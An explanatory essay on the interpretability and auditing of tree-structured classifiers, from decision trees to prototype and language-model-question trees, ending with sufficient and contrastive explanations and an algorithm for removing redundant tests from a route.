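# Reading and auditing a classifier built as a hierarchy of small classifiers

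## What a hierarchy of small classifiers is and what reading it should achieve

A classifier is a function, usually learned from examples, that assigns each input to a class. For example, it may label a loan application "grant" or "refuse", or a scan "healthy" or "ill". Some classifiers are trees of smaller classifiers. Each small classifier, or unit, makes one simple decision about the input and sends it down a branch to another unit or to a leaf, which holds a prediction. An input's route, which most of the literature calls the decision path, is the sequence of units and branches it follows from the first unit to its leaf. Decision trees are the best-known models of this kind and have a reputation for being easy to read. People who build them often offer the route as the explanation of a prediction, and the simplicity of each unit as proof that people can inspect the whole classifier.

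A tree for loan applications with only two units has all of these parts:

- Unit 1 tests whether income is at least 40,000. Yes leads to a leaf that holds "grant". No leads to unit 2.
- Unit 2 tests whether the applicant has a guarantor. Yes leads to "grant", no to "refuse".

An applicant who earns 32,000 and has a guarantor gets a no from unit 1 and a yes from unit 2, then reaches a leaf that holds "grant". The income test on this route is redundant, since a guarantor secures the loan at any income. An applicant who earns 55,000 reaches a leaf straight after unit 1, so nobody has to check for a guarantor. Utgoff and Brodley (1990), in *An Incremental Method for Finding Multivariate Splits for Decision Trees*, list this saving among the main advantages of decision trees, because obtaining a feature's value often costs something.

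In *Enlarging the Margins in Perceptron Decision Trees*, Bennett, Cristianini and colleagues give a definition that covers many kinds of unit. Given a set F of yes/no functions on the inputs, a tree over F has a function from F at each unit, two branches below each unit, and a class at each leaf. To classify an input x, every function in the tree is evaluated on x. Each value selects one of the two branches at its unit, so together the values determine exactly one route through the tree, and the prediction is the class at the end of it. The values at units off the route do not affect the prediction, so for the applicant on 55,000 it does not matter what unit 2 would return. How hard the tree is to read depends on which functions F contains and how many units the tree has.

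All of this assumes hard routing, in which each unit sends the input down exactly one branch. Under soft routing, each unit gives every branch a weight, and all the leaves contribute to the prediction. For someone on 39,000, a soft unit 1 might give 0.45 to "yes" and 0.55 to "no". Hard routing is easier to follow, but Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in a survey of models that combine trees with neural networks, point out that an input can't return after taking a wrong branch. If a clerk types 39,000 for 41,000, the application goes to unit 2 and, without a guarantor, is refused.

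### Kinds of unit and where they came from

Both units of the loan tree are single-feature units, which compare one feature with a threshold or value. Such units are standard in classification trees. Morgan and Sonquist were growing trees at the University of Michigan in the early 1960s, and in 1984 Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which is still one of the most popular methods. In *A Conversation with Jerry Friedman* (2015), Friedman recalls that statisticians did not see the purpose of CART, and that trees became popular through machine learning researchers, including Ross Quinlan, who wrote the rival program ID3.

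A linear unit compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. One for loans might take income, subtract half of existing debt, and test whether the result is at least 30,000. A tree of such units is called oblique because each unit can cut the space of inputs at any angle, while a single-feature unit can only cut at right angles to an axis. Separating the points below a sloping line takes one linear unit, or a staircase of single-feature cuts. Bennett and colleagues trace the idea to Breiman, who built it into CART. Utgoff (1988), in *Perceptron Trees*, combined the tree with the perceptron, an early trainable linear unit, and two years later Utgoff and Brodley put a linear unit at every decision point.

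Their paper acknowledges that simple tests can produce a large tree that is hard to understand, while richer tests can produce a small tree whose tests are hard to understand. In one exercise, their program had to learn the rule "a and b, or else c and e without d". After 775 training examples it had a tree of two linear units and three leaves, the same size as the loan tree. The most direct tree of single-feature units for this rule has eight units, because the tests on c, d and e have to appear twice. Each of those eight is trivial to read, but to understand the two linear units, a reader has to work out from a set of weights which combinations of features pass the threshold.

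A unit can also be a small neural network. Many such models are based on the hierarchical mixture of experts. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993) describes a tree with a "gating network" at each branching point and an "expert network" at each leaf. The gates give the branches positive weights that add up to one, and the tree blends the experts' outputs in those proportions, so the routing is soft. Despite their name, the gates in that paper are linear functions followed by a formula that turns scores into weights, so the border between two branches is straight and the weights change gradually across it. An earlier account by Jordan and Jacobs allows gates with curved borders. Other researchers have put small multilayer networks at the branching points and kept the routing hard. The definition of a route still applies to these trees, but the decision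 at each step may be too complex to state in a sentence.

### Three senses of transparency

Whether any of these models is interpretable depends on what the word means, and for a long time few people who used it defined it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three things people might mean when they call a model transparent.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan tree easily meets this standard. Lipton notes that in larger trees the number of units can grow much faster than the length of a route. A full tree with ten levels of two-way units has 1,023 units, but each input passes through only ten of them. Adding an eleventh level roughly doubles the number of units but adds only one test to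 each route. A person may therefore be able to follow every prediction by hand without being able to follow the model as a whole.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a unit corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The features must be meaningful as well as the units. If a feature is anonymous or heavily processed, nobody can say what a threshold on it tests, even though the test is simple. Weights that look meaningful can also be fragile. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

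Algorithmic transparency is about training. For a linear model, we can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on new data. Trees are less transparent in this sense than their reputation suggests. Finding the best tree is computationally very hard, so most programs grow one greedily. At each unit they choose the test that best separates the classes at that point, without ever checking whether a worse first test would have led to a better tree. Each step is easy to explain, but the method guarantees nothing about the resulting tree.

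Lipton concludes that decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Anyone who claims that a model is interpretable has to say in which sense. Researchers still use Lipton's three senses. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of ordinary decision trees to make them simulatable, which implies that a tree structure alone does not guarantee simulatability.

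### Explaining, describing and auditing

The three senses are properties of a model. Someone who has to approve a model also needs to know the purpose of reading it, and people tend to use "interpretable" for three different purposes without distinguishing them.

One purpose of reading the hierarchy is to explain a single decision. For an applicant who earns 32,000 and has no guarantor, the route through the hierarchy is "income below 40,000, no guarantor". The applicant can then dispute the income figure or find a guarantor. Lipton thinks explanations for people affected by a decision should work this way, with reasoning that others can check and a natural way to contest the result.

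Another aim is to describe the whole model. The loan tree is completely described by saying that it refuses exactly those applicants who earn less than 40,000 and have no guarantor. Good, Kovach and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees*, make the same distinction between "local" reading, along one route, and "global" reading of the tree as a nested division of all possible inputs. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, tells a well-known story about global reading. In the late 1970s Breiman grew a large tree to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and explained it to the state's judges on an overhead projector. One unit split off District N, where cases took longer. On the way out, Breiman heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

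Breiman tells this as evidence that people can read trees, and it is some evidence, though only an anecdote. It also shows how quickly a reader infers more than the model contains. The tree showed that delays in District N were longer, but not whether the people there were slow, had harder cases or had fewer staff. A reader can correctly describe how a model computes its output and still be wrong about the world.

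The remaining job is to audit the model, which means proving that a stated property holds or finding a case where it fails. Suppose a lender promises never to refuse anyone with a guarantor. The loan tree has only one "refuse" leaf, and the only route to it takes "no" at unit 2, so the promise holds for every possible applicant. If the lender also promises never to lend to anyone who earns under 20,000, that promise fails, and an applicant who earns 15,000 and has a guarantor is a counterexample. Explanations of individual decisions are a poor substitute for this check, because a reviewer could read ten thousand correct ones without coming across that applicant.

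Even a perfect reader of the tree cannot determine some properties from it. Whether men and women get loans at the same rate depends on who applies and on how income and guarantors are distributed among them, and the two units contain no information about either. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, seem right to treat fairness, privacy and causality as separate from interpretability, each with its own definition, measure and verification procedure. They also expect an interpretable model to make problems in these areas easier to find, which is plausible, but it does not mean that a readable model has passed an audit.

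### The claim, and the case for it

The strongest case for hierarchies of small classifiers consists of three claims. First, a person can state each unit's decision in a sentence. Second, under hard routing, the model does nothing with an input except make those decisions in order, so the route is the computation itself rather than a description of it that could be wrong. Third, because the model contains only these units and the leaves below them, a person who can check one unit can check them all in the same way. As early as 1990, Utgoff and Brodley wrote that a decision tree makes the process of classification "self-evident".

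The best-known defence of faithfulness is Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The usual alternative to a readable model is a complicated one explained by a second, simpler model that approximates it. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of cases, and nobody knows in advance which ones. It can also match the predictions but misstate the reasons for them. For example, ProPublica journalists used a linear model that included race to approximate COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, could have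 produced the same pattern. If people can read a model directly, they can check whether it depends on race.

One objection to readable models is that they predict less accurately, and Breiman believed this. In that paper, he gives trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gives random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advises aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. His view therefore supports the claim that trees are readable, but not the use of trees where accuracy suffers.

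Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the B applies to CART, not to trees in general. CART follows rules of thumb and optimises no overall objective, whereas current programs can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes. There is also reason to expect such trees to exist when outcomes are noisy, meaning that identical inputs can turn out differently. Many different models then fit about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. In the discussion of Breiman's own paper, Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac, reported that a plain scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman considered this an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm.

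The error rates in Breiman's paper fit this reply fairly well. On diabetes data, where every method makes many mistakes, a forest had an error rate of 24.2%, compared with 25.3% for a single tree. On images of letters, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, the forest cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4%. But it also cut the error from 30.4% to 22.0% on a small data set of glass types, which are hard to predict. The single trees were all CART trees, so better-optimised trees might have closed some of the gap with the forests.

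Readable models also have practical advantages. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. They made larger gains by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, independently of one another, about 73% of the forms contain a mistake. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does.

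This is a strong case, but only for a particular sort of model. Rudin limits the argument about accuracy to noisy problems and leaves vision and language to neural networks. Rudin also has in mind models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, and many trees in use are larger. Good and colleagues describe decision trees as the standard example of interpretable machine learning, but say that they are mostly not interpretable in practice, because realistic data lead to deep trees and practitioners turn to ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models by a vote or weighted sum. In their tests on handwritten digits, an ordinary tree needed about 320 units to reach 96.4% accuracy, and a random forest used about 38,000 to reach 99.3%. At a minute per unit, the tree would take a little over five hours to read, and the forest nearly sixteen working weeks.

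## Reading a single unit

The first unit of the loan tree tests whether income is at least 40,000. A reader can fully understand a single-feature unit like this one from the feature, the threshold and which branch goes with which answer, provided they know what the feature measures. That is easy with income, but programs that classify text often turn each document into a list of numbers, one per word. A word's number is high when the word is common in that document and rare in others. In *ACT*, Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) grew decision trees on such numbers and got units that tested words like "our" and "any". Anyone can apply these tests, but they give little idea why a message counts as spam. A test on "nasal" has a different problem, because it gives much the same result for "nasal congestion" and "no nasal congestion".

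### Linear units and their weights

The weights of a linear unit can't always be read as a list of what counts for and against an applicant, because different weights can produce the same decisions. Suppose a lender records income twice, as the applicant states it and as the employer confirms it, and the two figures are equal for everyone in the data. One linear unit gives the stated income a weight of 1 and the confirmed income a weight of 0. Another gives them weights of 3 and -2. Both have a threshold of 40,000. For someone whose income is x on both records, the second unit computes 3x - 2x = x, the same as the first. The two units route every example the same way, so the data give no reason to prefer either one. Someone reading the second unit's weights would conclude that confirmed income counts against an applicant, but the sign of that weight is meaningless, because any two weights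 that add up to 1, such as -9 and 10, give the same result.

The units disagree only when the two records differ. If an applicant states 38,000 and the employer confirms 36,000, the first unit computes 38,000 and outputs no, while the second computes 114,000 - 72,000 = 42,000 and outputs yes. So the weights correctly predict how a unit will classify an unusual applicant, but reveal little about what it learned from the usual ones. Real features are more often correlated than identical, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The size of a weight is no more reliable than its sign, because recording income in thousands multiplies its weight by 1,000 without changing any decision.

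Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values during training partly solves this problem. The sum is 5 for the pair (3, -2) and 1 for (1, 0), so training would favour (1, 0). But (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) also have a sum of 1. The penalty removes the misleading minus sign, but the way the weight is divided between the two records is still arbitrary.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, use this penalty on a harder problem, classifying small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags into ten classes. They trained a neural network, kept the layers that turn a picture into 400 numbers, and replaced the remaining layers with a tree of linear units. Their best tree has 12 leaves and 1,298 non-zero weights, compared with 59,134 in the layers it replaced. Its test error is 11.7%, about one percentage point higher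 than the network's. Changing two settings moved the non-zero weights up or down the tree. In three trees with test errors between 11.7% and 13.0%, the first unit used 122, 253 and 341 of the 400 numbers. The number of features a decision depends on is therefore partly a result of the settings.

Testing a linear unit on inputs that actually occur is a safer way to read it. If a reader raises both income records by 1,000, as a real pay rise would, the score goes up by 1,000 in both units, and the apparent difference between them disappears.

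### How a unit depends on those above it

Training fits a lower unit only to the inputs the units above send it. In the loan tree, only applicants who earn less than 40,000 reach the guarantor test. The training program chose that test because it worked for those applicants, so the test doesn't show whether guarantors matter among people who earn more.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán make this dependence explicit in their training method, which adjusts one unit while holding the others fixed. They call the training examples that currently reach the unit its "reduced set". For each of these examples, the method works out which branch would lead to the better prediction, then trains the unit to choose that branch. What the unit learns therefore depends on the units above it, which determine the examples it gets, and on the units below it, which determine which branch is better.

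One unit low in the researchers' best tree separates sneakers from bags, using 32 of the 400 numbers. Of the 60,000 training pictures, 6,439 reach it, and it sends 6,080 to a sneaker leaf and 359 to a bag leaf. Most bags have already branched off higher in the tree. Each of the 400 numbers depends on a known region of the picture, so they could map the regions the unit uses. The map is concentrated at the top left, where a bag usually has a corner and a shoe leaves a gap. They also found an oddly shaped bag that both the tree and the network had classified as a shoe. When they drew in the missing corner, both classified it as a bag.

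"Something fills the top-left corner" therefore describes this unit better than "bag". A coat would probably fill that corner too, but the first unit sends nearly all coats down the other branch, so training put little pressure on this one to keep coats out of the bag leaf. The paper says only that the corner is enough to tell the two classes apart "at that point in the tree", and any description of a lower unit needs a similar condition. Retraining a unit near the top can make the description of a lower one wrong even if the lower unit's weights stay the same.

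The map shows where in the picture a unit's evidence comes from, but it is much harder to tell what pattern the network's features respond to there.

### Neural-backed decision trees

When the features are themselves the output of a neural network, a reader may know every weight and still have no words for what the unit tests. Neural-backed decision trees are an attempt to supply the words afterwards. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, start from an ordinary trained image classifier. Its last layer holds one list of weights per class, and the class whose weights give the largest weighted sum of the image's features wins. They turn these lists into a hierarchy in three steps:

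1. Scale each class's list to the same length and treat it as a point, so that classes with similar weights lie close together.
2. Join the closest classes into a group, then keep joining the closest classes or groups until one group contains everything. Each join becomes a unit, and each class becomes a leaf.
3. Give every group the average of its classes' weights. A unit compares the weighted sums of the two groups below it and favours the larger.

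A weighted sum with averaged weights equals the average of the separate weighted sums, so a unit computes exactly whether the network's average score is higher for the classes on one side than for those on the other. Further training then adjusts the network so that the hierarchy as a whole predicts well.

The names come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by kind. If the leaves below a unit are "dog" and "cat", the program finds the most specific category that contains both and labels the unit "mammal". This label describes the leaves, and nothing in the procedure so far shows that the unit responds to mammals. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that WordNet has no entries for some things their units seem to pick up, such as a cylindrical shape or a watery setting.

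They therefore test the names. They propose a meaning for a unit, collect images of classes that were absent from training, pass them through the unit, and count how many take the branch that the name predicts. Elephants, for example, should go to "animal" in a tree that was trained on ten classes with no elephant among them. In one such tree, 80% to 95% of the images from unseen animal and vehicle classes took the right branch. In a second tree, with images from another collection, the names did less well:

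| Proposed name | Unseen classes | Unit correct | Original network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 74.8% | 66.1% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 54.9% | 45.5% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 67.8% | 51.4% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 77.8% | 69.3% |

The comparison with the original network makes the units look a little better than they are. A unit has only two possible answers, while the network has ten, so on the lower rows the network's answer can fall outside both of the unit's groups. Random guessing is a better baseline. It would score 50% on a balanced set, and the "placental or vertebrate" unit scores barely higher. That unit's name is also incoherent, since every placental mammal is a vertebrate. The name presumably arose because one side of the unit had a mixture of animals that only a broad category could cover.

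Two further checks show the limits of these names. When the researchers gave the classifier pictures of the seashore, 88% went to a group they describe as vehicles with a blue background, although the pictures contained no vehicles. The names also depend on the network's accuracy. A network with 97.6% accuracy produced a hierarchy that kept animals and vehicles apart, but one with 93.6% put aeroplanes, cats and frogs in the same group.

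The method loses very little accuracy. With soft routing, the tree scored 97.55% on the ten-class data, and the original network scored 97.62%. With 100 classes the tree was slightly better, at 82.97% against 82.09%, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection, it scored 76.60% against 77.23%. In a separate test with a smaller network and 100 classes, the hierarchy was taken from WordNet so that its groups would match the categories from the start. This lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 74.1%, so the groups that are easiest to name are not quite the ones that the network's features separate best.

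The studies with people are weaker evidence than they first appear. In one, participants saw three images and had to pick out the one the model had got wrong. They succeeded in 237 of 600 responses when shown the tree's sequence of decisions without the last one, and in 87 of 600 when shown heat maps of the important pixels. Guessing would give about 200 correct responses, so the tree was modestly better than guessing and the heat maps were worse. Wan and colleagues describe the tree's result as nearly three times better, but that compares it only with the heat maps. They also point out that about 37% of the tree's errors happen at the last decision, which participants could not see.

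In another study, participants classified badly blurred images with advice from both the tree and the original network. They followed the tree in 312 of 600 responses and the network in 167, although each was right in 30% of cases. When asked which explanation they trusted, 65.9% of those who chose one preferred the tree's, rising to 73.5% on images that the model had got wrong. The study presents this as improved trust. It looks to me more like a warning, because named units made people more willing to believe a model that was no more accurate.

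### ProtoTree and learned image parts

ProtoTree gives each unit a picture instead of a name. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) uses it to tell apart 200 species of bird and 196 types of car. A network divides each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, 256 of them for birds. Each unit has a list of the same length, called its prototype, and finds the patch whose numbers are closest to it. If the distance is d, the similarity is e^(-d), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Under hard routing, the image takes the branch for "part present" if the similarity is above 0.5, which corresponds to a distance below about 0.69.

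Training adjusts the prototypes along with the network, so they are only numbers until training ends. The program then replaces each one with the closest patch from a training image, which a person can look at. This has almost no effect on accuracy because the prototypes already lie very close to real patches. A route then reads like a field guide. For example, a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye lead to the scarlet tanager.

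After pruning, the ProtoTree for birds has about 200 prototypes, and an image passes through about 8 of them on average and never more than 9. The tree classifies 82.2% of test images correctly. ProtoPNet, the earlier model from which it takes the idea of prototypes, used 2,000 and reached 79.2%. The best model without readable units in the same comparison reached 87.5%. Five ProtoTrees together reach 87.2%, with about 1,000 prototypes in total.

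The words "red chest", however, come from the person who looks at the patch. The unit contains only the 256 numbers and the distance. Nauta and colleagues report that one unit tells grey catbirds from black terns by a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water behind them. The picture let people notice this bias, which counts partly in ProtoTree's favour. But Nauta and colleagues also say that it isn't always clear why the model rates an image as similar to a prototype, and that units near the top can be hard to interpret, probably because a single patch has to divide the species into two sets.

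The underlying criticism is that patches close together in a network's feature space may not look alike to a person, and vice versa. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated both failures on ProtoPNet. In one experiment, they added noise too faint for people to notice, and the network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than the real head had received. It still classified the bird correctly. In the other, they compressed the training images of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. When they later replaced a compressed test image with the clean original, similarity to the prototype dropped sharply, though the two images look almost the same. The model had been using traces of compression as evidence, which nobody could have told from the prototype's picture of a wing. I find the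 second experiment more worrying because the same problem can arise without an attacker, in a data set assembled from different sources.

Neither experiment used ProtoTree, but *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested it with people. Participants rated how similar the matched patches looked, and their ratings were almost unrelated to the model's scores (correlation 0.06). When asked to find the first step they disagreed with in a route, they scored 52.8%, which was indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The same people were right 86.5% of the time about a simple decision tree, so their difficulty was with the units rather than the idea of a tree. Each study had only 50 participants, recruited online, and bird experts might do better. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, describes the problem as unresolved. It reproduces a route from the *HIVE* research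 in which ProtoTree gives similarities of 0.960 to 0.993 to parts that may look unrelated to human eyes.

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), people who saw prototypes from ten everyday classes guessed the right class 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. ProtoTree's lower score deserves less weight because the two models use prototypes differently. ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to one class, while ProtoTree's units are meant to divide many classes at once, so a good ProtoTree prototype need not point to any single class. The same people judged 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's to be fully useful for identifying the class, which is a poor result for both.

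Hoffmann and colleagues present their criticism as a call for caution, and found that training on altered images makes the matches more robust but somewhat reduces accuracy. Nauta later developed PIP-Net with other colleagues. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) explains that PIP-Net trains on two altered views of the same patch, so that both should activate the same prototype, and pushes each patch to belong to only one prototype. This directly addresses patches that look alike but get different scores. It does less to ensure that everything matching one prototype looks alike, and *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users still often encounter PIP-Net prototypes with no clear concept behind them. PIP-Net also replaces the tree with a sum of scores.

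Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, took a bird classifier built with a newer model, ProtoViT, and replaced all its prototypes with the closest matches they could find among photographs of car parts. It still identified birds with 85% accuracy. Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototype pictures mean what they appear to mean. The car parts were chosen deliberately, though, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces such prototypes.

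### Units that are questions

The Agentic Classification Tree (ACT) seems to avoid the whole problem, because each of its units is a yes/no question in plain language. A language model reads the input, usually a piece of text, and its answer selects the branch. Grari and colleagues also use the language model to find the questions. The starting question for every unit is whether the example belongs "to the positive class", and the model isn't told what that class is. The model answers the question for all the training texts that reach the unit. A program measures how well the answers separate the classes, then the model describes how the correctly and incorrectly sorted texts differ and rewrites the question. After 10 or 20 rounds, the program keeps the question that separated the classes best.

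In one example, the task was to tell tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis in patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The opening question changed to one about "severe systemic symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss, or high fever", and then to whether the text shows evidence of coughing up blood. Separation was measured by Gini impurity, which is 0.5 for an even mixture of two classes and 0 for a perfect split. It fell from 0.495 to 0.470 to 0.468. Two equal branches would score 0.468 if about 63% of each belonged to one class. The final question is easy to understand and medically sensible, but on its own it separates the patients poorly.

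The full trees are more accurate. With four levels of questions, accuracy on this task was 82.3% for the best of four small language models and about 70% for the other three. An ordinary tree on word counts reached 78.8%. BERT, a language model retrained for the task, reached 90.3% but has no readable rules. On spam, ACT averaged 99.0%. The questions about symptoms average around 80 to 90 characters, and a typical route has about three. Five of the seven symptoms that ACT linked to tuberculosis also appear in standard medical sources, but it missed four others that those sources list.

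A readable question doesn't guarantee a readable decision. Anyone can read the opening question, but it has no definite meaning unless the class is known, and the model still answered yes or no for every text. A question about "severe" symptoms has the same fault to a lesser degree, because readers can't tell from the wording which symptoms the model counts as severe. The calculation that produces the answer is as opaque as any other in a large neural network, and Grari and colleagues warn that the model may hallucinate or answer inconsistently.

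Even so, I think plain-language questions are an improvement on prototypes. If the question is whether a patient reports coughing up blood, a nurse can check the model's answer against the same text, but nobody can check a similarity of 0.97 to a prototype that way. The benefit depends on people agreeing on the answer, which is a reason to prefer questions about stated facts to questions about severity or intent.

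### Testing a name on fresh examples

A WordNet label, a person's description of a prototype and an ACT question are all claims about how a unit will route inputs, so a reviewer can test them all the same way. The procedure below extends the one Wan and colleagues used.

1. Write the name as a rule that a person can apply without the model, and write down at least one rival. For "animal or vehicle", an obvious rival is "land or water in the background".
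2. Collect examples that played no part in training or in choosing the name. Use the units above to select those that would actually reach this unit, and keep any others in a separate set.
3. Include plenty of cases where the name and its rival predict different branches, such as seals in the sea and lorries on a road.
4. Have two people label the examples by the rule, without seeing what the unit does. If they often disagree with each other, the name is too vague to test.
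5. Run the examples through the unit and count the agreements separately for each kind of example. Compare them with the score from always choosing the more common branch.
6. Where possible, change only the named property and check that the branch changes, as with the corner drawn onto the bag. Then change only the rival property and check that it doesn't.

The separate counts in step 5 matter most. Suppose a reviewer tests the unit named "animal or vehicle" on 200 images, 50 from each of four groups. The unit correctly routes 48 animals on land, 30 animals in water, 46 vehicles on land and 49 vehicles on water. Its overall accuracy of 86.5% (173 of 200) looks acceptable, but its accuracy on animals in water is only 60%. The background therefore has a large influence on the unit, and the name is misleading for those images.

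If 90 of 100 examples agree with a name, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, so the reviewer should set the pass mark in advance and collect enough examples to tell whether the true rate meets it. If a name fails, the reviewer can try another but needs to test it on new examples, because anyone who tries enough names on the same set will eventually find one that fits by luck.

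## Turning a route into a correct explanation

In the loan tree, an applicant who earns 32,000 and has a guarantor gets the loan by the route "income below 40,000, has a guarantor". Both parts are true, but the income test is redundant and is on the route only because unit 1 comes before unit 2. An applicant who received this route as an explanation could reasonably but wrongly think that the low income had helped, perhaps through a scheme for people on modest pay.

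Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, found a tree of this shape in the first chapter of a book. It classifies a point as a cross if y is above 0.73 or x is above 0.64, and otherwise as a circle. A point with a low y and a high x follows the route "y not above 0.73, x above 0.64", although the second test alone is enough to make it a cross. To remove such unnecessary tests safely, a reader needs a precise definition of what an explanation must guarantee.

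### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Write κ(x) for the class that a model assigns to an input x, and suppose that it assigns class c to a particular input v. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for that prediction if

κ(x) = c for every input x that agrees with v on all the features in S.

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. All the features together always form a sufficient reason, so the useful ones are minimal, meaning that dropping any feature breaks the guarantee.

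A set Y of features is a contrastive reason if changing only features in Y can change the prediction, that is, if some input x differs from v only on features in Y and κ(x) ≠ c. Here too, the minimal sets are the interesting ones. A test on a route is redundant if the remaining tests on the route still guarantee the prediction.

The loan tree has four kinds of applicant:

| Applicant | Prediction | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
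|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000, guarantor | Grant | Guarantor | Guarantor |
| 32,000, no guarantor | Refuse | Income and guarantor together | Income; guarantor |
| 55,000, guarantor | Grant | Income; guarantor | Income and guarantor together |
| 55,000, no guarantor | Grant | Income | Income |

The refused applicant can change the outcome in either of two ways. The applicant in the third row has two separate reasons, and one of them, the guarantor, isn't on the route. A program can look for reasons among all the features or only among those on the route, and the two searches can give different answers.

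The last two columns determine each other. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive reason, because otherwise changing only features outside the sufficient reason could alter the prediction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use the stronger result that the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that include a feature from every contrastive reason, and vice versa. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) gives a three-feature example in which a woman called Susan gets a "yes". Her age and blood type are sufficient, and so are her age and weight. Changing the answer to "no" would require changing either her age or both her blood type and weight.

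A feature therefore appears in some minimal sufficient reason only if it also appears in some minimal contrastive reason. In the first row of the table, income appears in neither column, so it did not help guarantee the loan.

Taken literally, the definition fixes exact values, so the reason for the fourth applicant would be "income is 55,000". The test on the route, "income at least 40,000", is just as correct and more useful, so Izza and colleagues also define reasons in terms of the route's tests. In a tree that predicts reoffending, "two prior offences and aged 25" becomes "two or three prior offences and aged 25 or under". This is still narrower than necessary, since they note that any number of prior offences from two upwards would have given the same prediction. Newer definitions address this problem. The "general sufficient reasons" in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with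 Applications to XAI* include the information that Susan would still have got a "yes" with blood type B.

Terminology varies between papers. Many call a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation, a prime-implicant explanation or a PI-explanation. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "sufficient reason" for something closer to a contrastive reason, namely feature values that would have led to a different decision, as in "if the temperature had been mild, the decision would have been different from beach".

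### Dropping tests one at a time

The simplest algorithm that Izza and colleagues give for reducing a route works by searching the tree repeatedly:

1. Mark every feature that the route doesn't test as free, so that it may take any value. Mark the features on the route as fixed.
2. Choose a fixed feature and free it provisionally.
3. Search the tree from the first unit. Where a unit tests a free feature, follow every branch. Where it tests a fixed feature, follow only the branches that are compatible with the route.
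4. If the search reaches a leaf with a different prediction, fix the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.
5. Do the same for each of the other features on the route. Those that are still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient reason.

For the applicant on 32,000 with a guarantor, suppose the program frees income first. The search follows both branches of unit 1. One leads straight to "grant". The other leads to unit 2, where the guarantor is fixed, so it also ends at "grant". The search finds no "refuse" leaf, so income stays free. Next the program frees the guarantor. The search can now take "no" at both units and reach "refuse", so the program fixes the guarantor again. The resulting explanation is "has a guarantor".

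One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient. If freeing a feature allows another prediction while several other features are fixed, it still does so when fewer of them are fixed. The program therefore never has to retest a feature it has put back.

Each search visits each unit or leaf at most once. For a tree with |T| units and leaves and |F| features, the time to reduce one route grows at most in proportion to |T| × |F|, written O(|T| × |F|). Reducing every route multiplies this by the number of routes. In a full tree with ten levels, which has 2,047 units and leaves, reducing one route takes at most 20,470 visits, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

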